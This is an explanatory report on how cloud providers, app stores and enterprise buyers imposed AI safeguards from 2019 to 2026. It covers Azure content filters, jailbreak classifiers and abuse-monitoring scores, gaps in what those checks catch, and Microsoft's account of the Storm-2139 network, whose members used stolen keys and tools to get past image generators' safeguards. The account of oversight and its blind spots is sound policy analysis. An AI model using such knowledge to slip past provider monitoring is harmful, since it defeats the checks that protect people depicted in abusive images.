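# How cloud platforms, app stores and enterprise buyers set AI safeguards, 2019 to 2026

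## Who can set rules for an AI product, and what the law required

Most people who use an AI product never deal with the company that trained its model. Another company built the app or workplace tool they use, which runs on rented computers and reached them through an app store or their employer's purchasing department. A *gatekeeper* is a private company that can deny an AI product's maker access to customers by refusing to host, distribute or buy the product. Cloud providers, app stores and large corporate buyers are all gatekeepers.

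Between 2019 and 2026, cloud providers screened the inputs and outputs of the AI models they hosted, and app stores applied content rules and age ratings to AI apps. Corporate buyers began asking suppliers for certification to standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Legislatures moved more slowly. The US Congress passed no binding statute on the most advanced models, and the European Union passed a broad AI law and then postponed much of it. People disagree about whether the private safety rules made up for the missing public ones or arose for other reasons.

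### From the model to the phone

When a user of a photo-editing app uploads a picture and types an instruction, the app sends both from the phone to a data centre, where an AI model alters the picture and returns it. The app's maker probably did not train that model. A company that trains AI models is a *developer*. The app's maker is a *deployer*, a company that builds a product or service on a model, often someone else's.

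The developer can set conditions before any gatekeeper does. Its terms of service and usage policy let it reject a deployer, forbid certain uses and cut off access later. This works while the model stays on computers that the developer or its partners control. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, it can rely only on a licence, because it can't cut off access to downloaded copies.

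Many deployers buy access from a cloud provider instead. *Hyperscalers* here means the largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A provider can refuse or suspend an account under its service agreement and the attached acceptable-use policy. Its other powers depend on what it sells. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines companies that rent out raw computing power. These companies see billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. That is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing the job used. To check what data went into the training, they would need access to the customer's own code and data.

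The photo app uses a ready-made hosted model, a type of service Heim and colleagues left out of their scope. The provider's systems handle every prompt and output, so the provider can run a *content filter*, a classifier that checks each one and blocks it if it falls in a banned category. The provider can also do *abuse monitoring*, searching many requests from one customer for patterns of misuse, which may lead to review and suspension. Some customers negotiate *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs after answering a request, so it has much less data to search.

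Cloud companies have been reluctant to police their customers' services. The Carnegie Endowment's *Content Moderation*, an overview of the problem for cloud services generally, describes an unclear split of responsibility. Customers are supposed to police their own services. When they will not, regulators and the public turn to the cloud company, which resists liability and tries to return the work to the customer. The cloud company may also have no way to remove a single item from a customer's service. It can still suspend the customer, as AWS did in January 2021 with Parler, a social network popular with far-right groups.

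Apple and Google each require app makers to accept a developer agreement and a set of content rules, which let their app stores reject an app, demand changes or remove it after release. The stores also display an *age rating*, a minimum age calculated largely from the app maker's own answers. Reviewers see only how the app behaves on the day they test it, and the deployer can later replace the model on its server without submitting anything new to the store. If a store rejects an app, the deployer can often offer the same service on a website.

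The customer is at the end of the chain. Consumers can accept the terms or go elsewhere, while corporate buyers can also send a questionnaire, ask for a certificate, write audit rights into the purchase contract or decline to sign. The seller loses only one sale when one buyer refuses, so buyers have influence mainly when many of them ask for the same thing.

The same company sometimes fills several of these roles. Google trains models, runs a hyperscale cloud and owns an app store. Heim and colleagues also point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and to Anthropic's ties with both AWS and Google Cloud. The developer subject to a gatekeeper's rule may therefore be the gatekeeper's business partner or another part of the same company.

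### What the law required

In 2019, consumer protection and data protection law applied to the photo app as they did to any other software, and cloud companies already had legal duties concerning child sexual abuse material. Neither the US federal government nor the European Union had a law that placed safety duties specifically on AI products.

The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, directs federal agencies, according to the House Science Committee (2026). In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies and then issued Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety. Apple joined the commitments in July 2024, the White House (2024) announced. President Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry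 in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct.

Congress has legislated on one harm that a photo app can cause. *Non-consensual intimate imagery* (NCII) means real or AI-made sexual images of a person who did not agree to them, and a *nudify app* can turn a photo of a clothed person into such an image. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish NCII. According to the privacy association IAPP, the ban took effect immediately and added to a patchwork of criminal deepfake rules in almost every state. Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty (FTC, 2026).

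The act applies to people who post the images and platforms that leave them up, but it does not ban the tools that make them. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation and describes a "covered platform" as a website, app or online service that provides a forum for user-generated content. A nudify app that makes a picture and returns it to the user without providing a forum does not seem to fit that description, and its maker has not necessarily published anything.

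European law has only recently required some AI products to have safeguards, meaning measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or being used to cause it. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after their publication, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). They added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of identifiable people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the bans cover both systems designed to make such images and systems from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them because reasonable and effective safeguards are missing. The bans could therefore apply to an ordinary photo editor with inadequate safeguards.

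The same amendments delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Tools that rank job applicants, which corporate buyers purchase in large numbers, would be high-risk, while photo editors rarely would be. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. ComplexDiscovery reported that the amendments kept both the August 2026 date for the Act's general application and the full enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU's central supervisor. The dates are now as follows.

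| Date | What applies under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions; full enforcement role for the AI Office |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make NCII or child sexual abuse material; transparency duties for generators of synthetic content that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
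| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

In 2026, the written US policy on the most capable models, often called frontier models, differed from reported practice. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which the government may examine the national security risks of an advanced system for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order*, and the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models. Six weeks later, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, but an official replied that the White House does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*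 (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised a testing framework in August without making it public. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

The text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is public. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon attended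 the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord but did not sign it, so Google is the only hyperscaler among the signatories.

The six companies set deadlines in December, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

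The United States has no binding federal statute on frontier AI. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier bills before Congress as of 4 December. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One such state law, passed by California in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

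No US federal statute bound frontier developers at any point in the period. Federal law on AI-made sexual images covered publishing them and, from May 2026, taking them down, but it did not cover the apps that made them. In Europe, a specific ban on such apps came in the last month of the period, and most duties for high-risk AI systems had not yet taken effect.

### Three accounts of the private rules

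Gatekeepers were writing rules for AI products during these same years, and there are three rival explanations of what they were doing.

One explanation is that cloud platforms, app stores and enterprise buyers filled a gap in the law. They already had contracts with the companies they wanted to restrain, could change their terms without a vote, and could act on a bad product the day they found it. Heim and colleagues give this view some support. They argue that governments were drafting AI rules without good means of detecting violations, and that cloud companies are well placed to detect them. But they propose making this a legal duty. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities, and to banks, which must keep records and help stop illicit flows of money. Airlines and banks do this because the law requires it, whereas the gap-filling explanation depends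 on gatekeepers having acted when the law did not require them to.

A less flattering account is that gatekeepers relay pressure from officials, courts and the press. An official with no power to ban an app can write to the store that carries it, and a reporter can ask the store for comment. The Carnegie Endowment's remark that regulators and the public turn to cloud companies fits this account well. The letters that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent in May 2026 to more than a dozen companies, including Amazon, Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft, partly fit it too. FOX 5 DC's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) reported that the letters set out the act's requirements and penalties. They concerned the companies' own duties as platforms, so they are little evidence of how those companies set rules for others, but they do show how few companies an official needs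 to contact to apply pressure.

The remaining possibility is that gatekeepers repeated what developers had already decided. A cloud provider that resells a developer's model has good reason to pass on the developer's usage policy and little reason to write a stricter one. In July 2024, Apple signed commitments that AI companies had made the year before. It seems to have been repeating their decisions, but also relaying government pressure, since the White House had collected those commitments. Government texts can also start with developers. Stan cites reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg conceived the September accord and circulated the draft, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, observed that the companies had already taken or promised some of its steps.

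A company can fill a gap in one year and pass on pressure in another, so the explanations have to be compared for each rule. Four tests help to tell them apart.

1. Did the rule come before a law? What matters is when companies could see the law coming, which may be long before it applied. A store that first banned nudify apps in November 2026 would have beaten the EU's ban by a few weeks, but the text had been public since July.
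2. Did the gatekeeper adopt it without outside pressure? A letter from a regulator, a lawsuit or a damaging news story shortly beforehand points towards the relay account. Silence proves less, because officials can also apply pressure in private.
3. Did it demand more than developers already did? The comparison is with developers' usage policies on the same date. A rule that matches them supports repetition, however early it came. Where one company is both gatekeeper and developer, the useful evidence is what it demanded of other firms.
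4. Did enforcement change what products do? Removing an app achieves little if it returns under another name or carries on as a website, and a good deal more if the maker takes out the harmful feature. Relayed or repeated rules may pass this test too. But a rule that changed no product filled no gap, even if it was early, voluntary and strict.

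## 2019 to 2022: Cloud companies restrict access to their own AI services

In 2019 a business with an Amazon or Microsoft cloud account could rent a ready-made model that found faces in photographs, turned speech into text or translated a document. This arrangement is known as *AI as a service*. The customer needs no training data and little expertise, and never handles the model itself. The cloud companies had developed most of these models themselves and also decided who could use them, so any restriction reduced sales of their own products.

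*Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee et al., 2023) sorts the services by how much control the customer keeps. On an AutoML platform, customers build a model with the provider's tools. An AI API gives them a finished model to call from their own software, and a fully managed service is already set up for a particular task. The early restrictions mostly concerned finished models, whose uses are hard to know in advance. One customer might use an object recogniser to sort warehouse stock, while another uses the same model for video surveillance.

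*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) examined the big cloud providers' prices, technical limits and published principles, but did not review their contracts systematically. The study came from a University of Cambridge group with some Microsoft funding. It described the selling as fairly "hands-off", since a customer could start with a few clicks. Nearly all the exceptions it found involved face services. Google did not sell face recognition as a service because of its potential for abuse. Microsoft had turned away a police customer and capped the rate of requests to its face service. Amazon's service would not detect more than 100 faces in one image, though the paper could not establish whether this was because of worries about surveillance.

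### Face recognition and the police

In late May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Between 8 and 11 June, three companies announced limits on face recognition.

IBM acted first, telling Congress in a letter that it no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition or analysis software, Fortune (2020) reported. Its decision was the broadest of the three because it applied to every kind of customer, though the term "general purpose" did not rule out systems built for a single buyer.

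On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service. Organisations such as Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children could still use it to find trafficking victims and missing children. An Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News said Amazon did not answer questions about whether the moratorium covered federal agencies.

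Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the next day that the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) noted that Microsoft had no US police customers for the technology at the time. An internal committee decided on sales to some other buyers, using criteria that Microsoft declined to publish.

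The Amazon and Microsoft rules excluded police departments as a type of customer, so a department could not qualify even with proof of accuracy or a judge's warrant.

No federal statute governed police use of face recognition in June 2020. Congressional Democrats had proposed a police reform bill to limit federal officers' use of it and ban its use with body cameras, according to coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using it in May 2019, and Washington State had passed a law on government use in March 2020. Amazon's one-year moratorium reached further than San Francisco's ban because it applied to police departments across the country. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to write rules. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, the ACLU (2021) reported.

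No law forced these companies to act, but they had been under pressure for years. An audit published in 2018 by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, found that IBM's software made errors on almost 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. A federal standards agency later confirmed the findings, according to Consumer Reports. Also in 2018, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, revealed that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police, and it led a coalition against the sales from then on (ACLU, 2020). Amazon's own employees wanted the sales to stop. Shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May 2020, two weeks before the moratorium (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*).

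Given that history, Amazon's decision does not look spontaneous. It fits the relay account, except that much of the pressure came from campaigners, staff and shareholders rather than officials.

Advocacy groups called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt", according to *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (Thorbecke, 2020). *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) reported a more specific complaint against Microsoft. Matt Cagle of the ACLU accused the company of backing state bills that would "legitimize and expand" police use. Smith had been asking for legislation for two years, and a Washington State bill that borrowed heavily from his proposals had failed twice. If Cagle was right, Microsoft was refusing to sell to police until a law passed while lobbying for laws that would allow those sales.

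Amazon's moratorium took Rekognition away from police users such as a sheriff's office in Oregon, which had matched surveillance images against old mug shots, while Microsoft's pledge cut off no existing customers. Neither company could stop police departments from buying elsewhere, and Smith warned that responsible companies might cede the market to less careful ones.

### Microsoft asks customers what they plan to do

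In November 2021 Microsoft introduced the Azure OpenAI Service, which gave its cloud customers access to GPT-3, a language model made by its partner OpenAI. At launch the service was open by invitation only, to customers with a well-defined use and a plan for using the model responsibly. Neither the United States nor the EU had a law aimed at language models at the time.

For more than a year, OpenAI's models were harder to get from Microsoft than from OpenAI itself. OpenAI had put a waiting list on its paid interface in 2020, and it reviewed apps built on GPT-3 before they went live. It dropped the waiting list in the same month that Microsoft announced its service, but Microsoft still required applications after opening the service more widely in January 2023.

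On 21 June 2022, Microsoft also restricted access to face recognition, under a policy called Limited Access. InnovationAus' *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI* reports that new customers had to apply before they could use face recognition in three Azure services, and existing customers would lose it on 30 June 2023 unless Microsoft had approved their applications. Approval depended on the proposed use, and acceptable uses included spotting duplicate or blocked users and personalising a shared device. Fortune (2022) reported that Uber was already using Microsoft's technology to check that the person driving matched the account on file.

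Only customers who worked directly with Microsoft's account team could apply. This probably made it easier for Microsoft to know who its applicants were, but it also shut out small firms with harmless plans, since a start-up that paid by credit card had no account manager.

Microsoft removed some features from Azure Face, which would no longer infer a person's emotional state, gender or age, or describe their smile, hair or make-up. The company said that experts did not agree on what emotions are, and also cited privacy and the difficulty of reading feelings from faces across different settings. According to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition tech in push for ‘responsible AI’*, it kept the option of using these features in "controlled accessibility scenarios". The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* said the change was narrower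 than the headlines suggested, because it applied only to Azure Face and Microsoft had promised only to "carefully analyse" other systems said to detect emotions.

Microsoft's decision seems to have been at least partly voluntary. *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (Hill, 2022) reports that activists and academics had objected to such software for years, and that Microsoft acknowledged some of their criticisms. But the announcement followed a two-year internal review, and no protests comparable to those of 2020 came just before it. Microsoft also had reason to expect regulation, because the EU had published its draft AI Act in April 2021. For most emotion recognition, however, the draft only required that people be told about it, so Microsoft went further than the draft by removing the feature.

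Lewicki and colleagues observed that neither the EU's proposal nor the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, took account of one provider serving many customers, each with its own uses and risks. Under Limited Access, Microsoft addressed this by asking each customer about its planned uses. Of the restrictions in this period, this one has the best claim to have filled a gap in the proposed laws, at least for customers who described their plans truthfully.

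### AWS suspends Parler

AWS suspended its customer Parler, a social network, within days of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. This was the most drastic use of a cloud company's power in these years, though it did not involve AI services. AWS said Parler had failed to deal with posts that encouraged violence. Google and Apple had already removed the app from their stores. Parler was offline for about a month, until it found another host.

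The objection to AWS deciding who may speak is that it lacks legitimacy because nobody elected it, and few people had thought of it as having that role. The Carnegie Endowment raises several concerns. A handful of providers host much of the internet, so their policies shape what people can say online. The law often doesn't require them to disclose how they moderate content or respond to takedown requests, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a government or an advocacy group was behind a decision. Countries that depend on foreign providers may also be subject to another culture's idea of hate speech.

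Defenders of AWS reply that a host may choose its customers, and that Parler had agreed to an acceptable-use policy and was free to go elsewhere. They add that forcing a company to carry material it finds dangerous would itself be a serious use of state power. Parler sued, and a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service.

The reply is convincing when a customer can choose from many other hosts. It is weaker when the few large ones all refuse, or when moving takes a month and the customer's users leave in the meantime. It also doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. AWS at least had a written policy that Parler could read, but a firm that Microsoft's face recognition committee turned down in 2020 could not look up the criteria.

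The objection is stronger for AI services than for server rental, because a company that rents out a model supplies part of what the customer's product does, not only the machines that run it. Lewicki and colleagues warn that providers may spread their own "views, values and priorities" through the many applications that depend on their services.

### Proposals for finding misuse after the sale

Outsiders mostly can't see what a customer does with a rented model, whereas anyone with an account could read Parler's posts. An application form records only what the customer said it would do. The providers' terms set conditions of use, but Javadi and colleagues found little discussion of any general framework for appropriate uses, or of how providers would check how customers used the models.

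They proposed to begin with records that providers already had. Amazon, Microsoft and Google charged by the request or the image, so they had to count what each customer sent. A monitoring system could combine those counts with other information, such as the images themselves or the results the model returned, and compare them with a list of "misuse indicators". For a face service, the researchers suggested these:

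- A high rate of requests, many faces in one image, or many different faces over time could point to surveillance of a population.
- Repeated searches for one face across unrelated images could mean that the customer was tracking someone.
- Certain objects alongside the faces could reveal the setting. A customer whose images kept showing both faces and placards might be screening protests.

The indicators would miss some misuse because nobody had foreseen it. To catch it, the provider could compare a customer's behaviour with its past behaviour or with that of other customers, and look into any sharp difference. Javadi and colleagues presented the indicators as grounds for a closer look. Neither a match nor a sharp difference would prove wrongdoing, since a company that sells photographs of marathon runners, for example, has a legitimate reason to process thousands of faces.

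In a 2021 follow-up, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, Javadi, Norval and colleagues tested parts of the idea. They converted faces into sets of numbers and grouped similar ones, which showed promise for estimating how many different people a service had processed. Grouping customers by usage in a similar way picked out the unusual ones. The researchers also listed what a provider would have to settle before relying on an indicator, including how easily a customer could evade it and how long to keep the records.

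The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, made it risky for providers to inspect customers' images for misuse. A provider that did so would probably become legally responsible for that processing. Some of the data would be specially protected, and the provider would probably need explicit consent from the people pictured to process it. But it could not identify those people without first processing the images.

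EU liability law also gave providers a reason not to monitor their services. It protected passive hosts from responsibility for illegal material they did not know about, and a provider that searched for such material might lose that protection. Javadi and colleagues thought providers might therefore prefer to "play dumb".

Cobbe and Singh (2021) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* that AI service providers had no protection under EU law from liability for their customers' illegal activity, and were often jointly responsible with customers for handling personal data. If they were right, a provider gained much less than it may have thought by not monitoring how customers used its services. The Institute for Law & AI has since concluded that US law generally leaves companies enough freedom to monitor their services. Cloud providers began to do this for language models on a large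 scale from 2023.

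## 2023 to 2025: Content filters and abuse monitoring in cloud AI services

In June 2023, Microsoft was storing all Azure OpenAI prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It stored nothing for customers it had allowed to turn the monitoring off, Mackie (2023) reported in *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy*. Three years earlier, Javadi and colleagues had thought that cloud companies might prefer to know little about what customers did with rented models. Microsoft chose to monitor its customers' use before any law in the United States or the EU required it to. Amazon and Google also monitored their AI services but stored less of the traffic.

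### One account on Azure OpenAI

Suppose the maker of a photo-editing app connects it to one of OpenAI's image models through Azure. The app has no filter of its own, but Microsoft's default filter covers every request. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, the filter's classifiers in February 2025 checked for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rated the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. The filter blocked anything rated medium or high, whether it came from the user or the model.

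When a filter blocks image generation, the app receives no picture, only an error naming the category. Microsoft runs extra checks on some models, which can block image prompts that ask for a public figure or a deceptive picture of a political candidate, and text output that matches protected text or code. Another classifier checks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards.

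The severity levels mostly measure how graphic, hostile or practical the content is. Microsoft rates a person's account of their own self-harm as low if they are seeking help, so it passes the default filter, while a request for instructions is rated medium and blocked. More oddly, a historical reference to the Holocaust counts as medium under violence, even if it does not glorify violence. Read strictly, that definition means the default filter would block parts of a school history lesson.

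The photo app raises the separate problem of consent. Microsoft rates sexual images by how explicit they are and counts "non-sexual nudity" as safe. A classifier that examines only the finished picture cannot determine whether the person in it consented. The filter would probably block a pornographic fake because it is pornographic, but under these definitions it could allow a plain nude of a real person, unless the model itself refused to make it.

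The filter checks each request separately, while abuse monitoring follows the account over time. If one of the app's users keeps rewording a request that the filter blocks, the blocks count towards a score for the app maker's account. Microsoft bases the score on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is worsening and whether the behaviour looks intentional, for example because of repeated jailbreak attempts.

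Microsoft reviews accounts that look abusive. It may have an AI model check a sample of the flagged prompts and outputs, a step it added to its documentation in November 2024. If the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the material. The employee needs a manager's approval, must use a secure workstation and, for services deployed in the European Economic Area, must be located there. These restrictions may partly be a response to European data protection law.

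If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the app maker, which is responsible for its users' behaviour even though it may know nothing about them. The app maker usually gets a chance to explain what happened or fix it, perhaps by banning the user or adding a check of its own. If it does neither, Microsoft may suspend or end its access. If the abuse is severe or recurring, Microsoft may do so without giving it that chance. Microsoft does not state what score triggers the email, so the app maker can't tell how close it is to receiving one.

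### Turning the safeguards down or off

Microsoft lets any customer change the severity thresholds, but customers need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off or to modify the abuse monitoring. It accepts applications only from customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. The two permissions are separate. A crisis charity might need the filter off to process messages about suicide, while a law firm might accept the filter but be unable to let Microsoft's staff read its clients' documents.

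Under modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft does not store prompts and outputs for review, and its employees do not read them. Microsoft may still run automated checks while it handles each request, and it can slow or suspend a customer's account if those checks detect severe or recurring abuse. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on.

Microsoft warns that detection without human review "may be less accurate". When automated review is inconclusive, nobody can read the exchange to decide, so Microsoft may miss real abuse or send a warning to an innocent customer. Because no records are stored, Microsoft also can't go back through last month's traffic when it learns of a new kind of misuse to see who else was doing it.

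Monitoring became more important over these years because Microsoft asked customers for less information before giving them access. In July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could use the service only for purposes they had selected on a registration form. Microsoft has since dropped the form for most models and now asks for an application only from customers who want a restricted model or weaker safeguards.

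### Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that offers models from Amazon and other companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. AWS makes fewer safeguards compulsory than Microsoft does. Every Bedrock customer has to accept terms of use and automated abuse detection. Filters like Azure's are part of Bedrock Guardrails, an optional tool that can also block topics or remove personal details, according to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*. If the photo app's maker never set up Guardrails, the app would rely on the model's own training and Bedrock's abuse detection.

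Customers can't opt out of detection of child sexual abuse material. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated systems look for it in the images that customers send and the images that models produce. AWS may block the request, keep and examine the flagged image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. This is an exception to AWS's general rule that its staff have no access to customers' prompts and outputs. Another exception covers some models, whose traffic AWS may keep for up to 30 days. US law requires online providers to report apparent child abuse images once they know of them, but not to search for them, so AWS does so by choice.

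When Bedrock's systems find a possible violation of any kind, AWS may email the customer for an explanation. It can suspend a customer for breaking the terms or for not replying. AWS asks customers to acknowledge an abuse report within 24 hours, investigate, fix the cause and report back. A customer that thinks AWS is wrong can send examples of its prompts and explain its business. As a starting point, AWS supplies a small sample of prompt identifiers, which the customer checks against its own logs. But Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a customer that never turned it on may find little to investigate.

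Google's equivalent service was Vertex AI, since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. In September 2025 Google ran classifiers over the service's traffic and kept prompts only when activity looked suspicious enough to investigate. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, it could keep them for up to 30 days, and its employees could read them and contact the customer. By August 2026 Google had raised the limit to 90 days.

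| Service | What the provider keeps to look for abuse | Who may read it | Which customers can avoid this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Prompts and outputs set aside for human review | Microsoft employees, if automated review is unsure or unavailable | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme |
| Amazon Bedrock | Usually nothing, apart from apparent child abuse images and traffic to some models | AWS staff, in those exceptional cases | Most customers, because AWS does not normally keep their data |
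| Vertex AI (September 2025) | Suspicious prompts, for up to 30 days | Google employees | Customers who pay by invoice, and others by approved request |

### Whose policy the cloud enforces

A customer that chooses a model on Bedrock must also follow the usage policy of the model's maker. AWS looks for violations of both that policy and its own, and it can suspend a customer over either. *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, written by two AWS engineers, advises customers to read the maker's policy before building anything. Makers' policies differ on law enforcement, surveillance, face recognition and automated decisions about people. Some bans are absolute, while the maker may grant exceptions to others.

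Amazon itself decided in 2020 that police could not use Rekognition. On Bedrock, the company that trained a language model largely decides whether a police department can use it. If that company refuses, the department can look for a more permissive developer on the same service. This is the strongest evidence so far for the view that gatekeepers repeat developers' rules.

Google does something similar with Anthropic's models. Customers who use them on Google's platform have to follow Anthropic's terms. Google enforces those terms with its own abuse monitoring, and customers who break them risk losing their accounts.

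Azure OpenAI fits this pattern less well. Microsoft applies its own Code of Conduct, runs its own classifiers and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. It also applies default filters to other makers' models when it hosts them and customers reach them through an interface. These filters block text rated medium severity or higher and images rated low severity or higher, though Microsoft can't filter certain types of model. Customers must still comply with the maker's licence, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. When a model has weak safeguards of its own, Microsoft's default filter is stricter than the developer's requirements, as the gap-filling explanation would predict.

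### Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft's incident response team found that someone had stolen a customer's access key for an image generator and was using it to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. The team cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft's May 2025 account of the incident.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network that the company calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, some members built tools for getting past the safeguards of AI services, and others supplied those tools to people who used them to make abusive images. The tools worked on Azure OpenAI and other companies' services. Microsoft alleges that the network produced thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour, many sexually explicit or violent.

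Microsoft sued the operators of an Azure abuse network, whose names it did not yet know, in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. When the case became public in January 2025, Masada said in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft had also cut off the network's access and strengthened its own safeguards.

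In February Microsoft named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. By May it was referring others to law enforcement agencies. Microsoft mentioned no judgment or arrest in its account that month.

The usual abuse monitoring steps would not have been enough here. The network used other people's accounts, so a warning email would have gone to a theft victim. Cancelling a key closed only one of the network's routes in. Microsoft needed a court order to go further. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was still five months away, and Microsoft relied on laws against computer misuse and copyright violations, among others.

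Microsoft appears to have started the case without outside pressure, though it had a commercial motive because the network was reselling access that paying customers had bought. The evidence that the lawsuit worked is mixed. Microsoft closed the weaknesses it had found and seized the network's website. It also cites quarrels among members, some of whom emailed its lawyers to blame one another, as proof of a "powerful deterrent impact". The quarrels suggest that members were frightened in early 2025, but not that they gave up.

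### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It also reported that the military was using Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance.

In May, after employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

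The Guardian published a more specific report on 6 August, produced with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It said that a unit of the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry.

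The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including information on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and did not open the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy commitments to the customer. The earlier review had found no violation, and Microsoft learned what to look for only from the newspaper's reporting.

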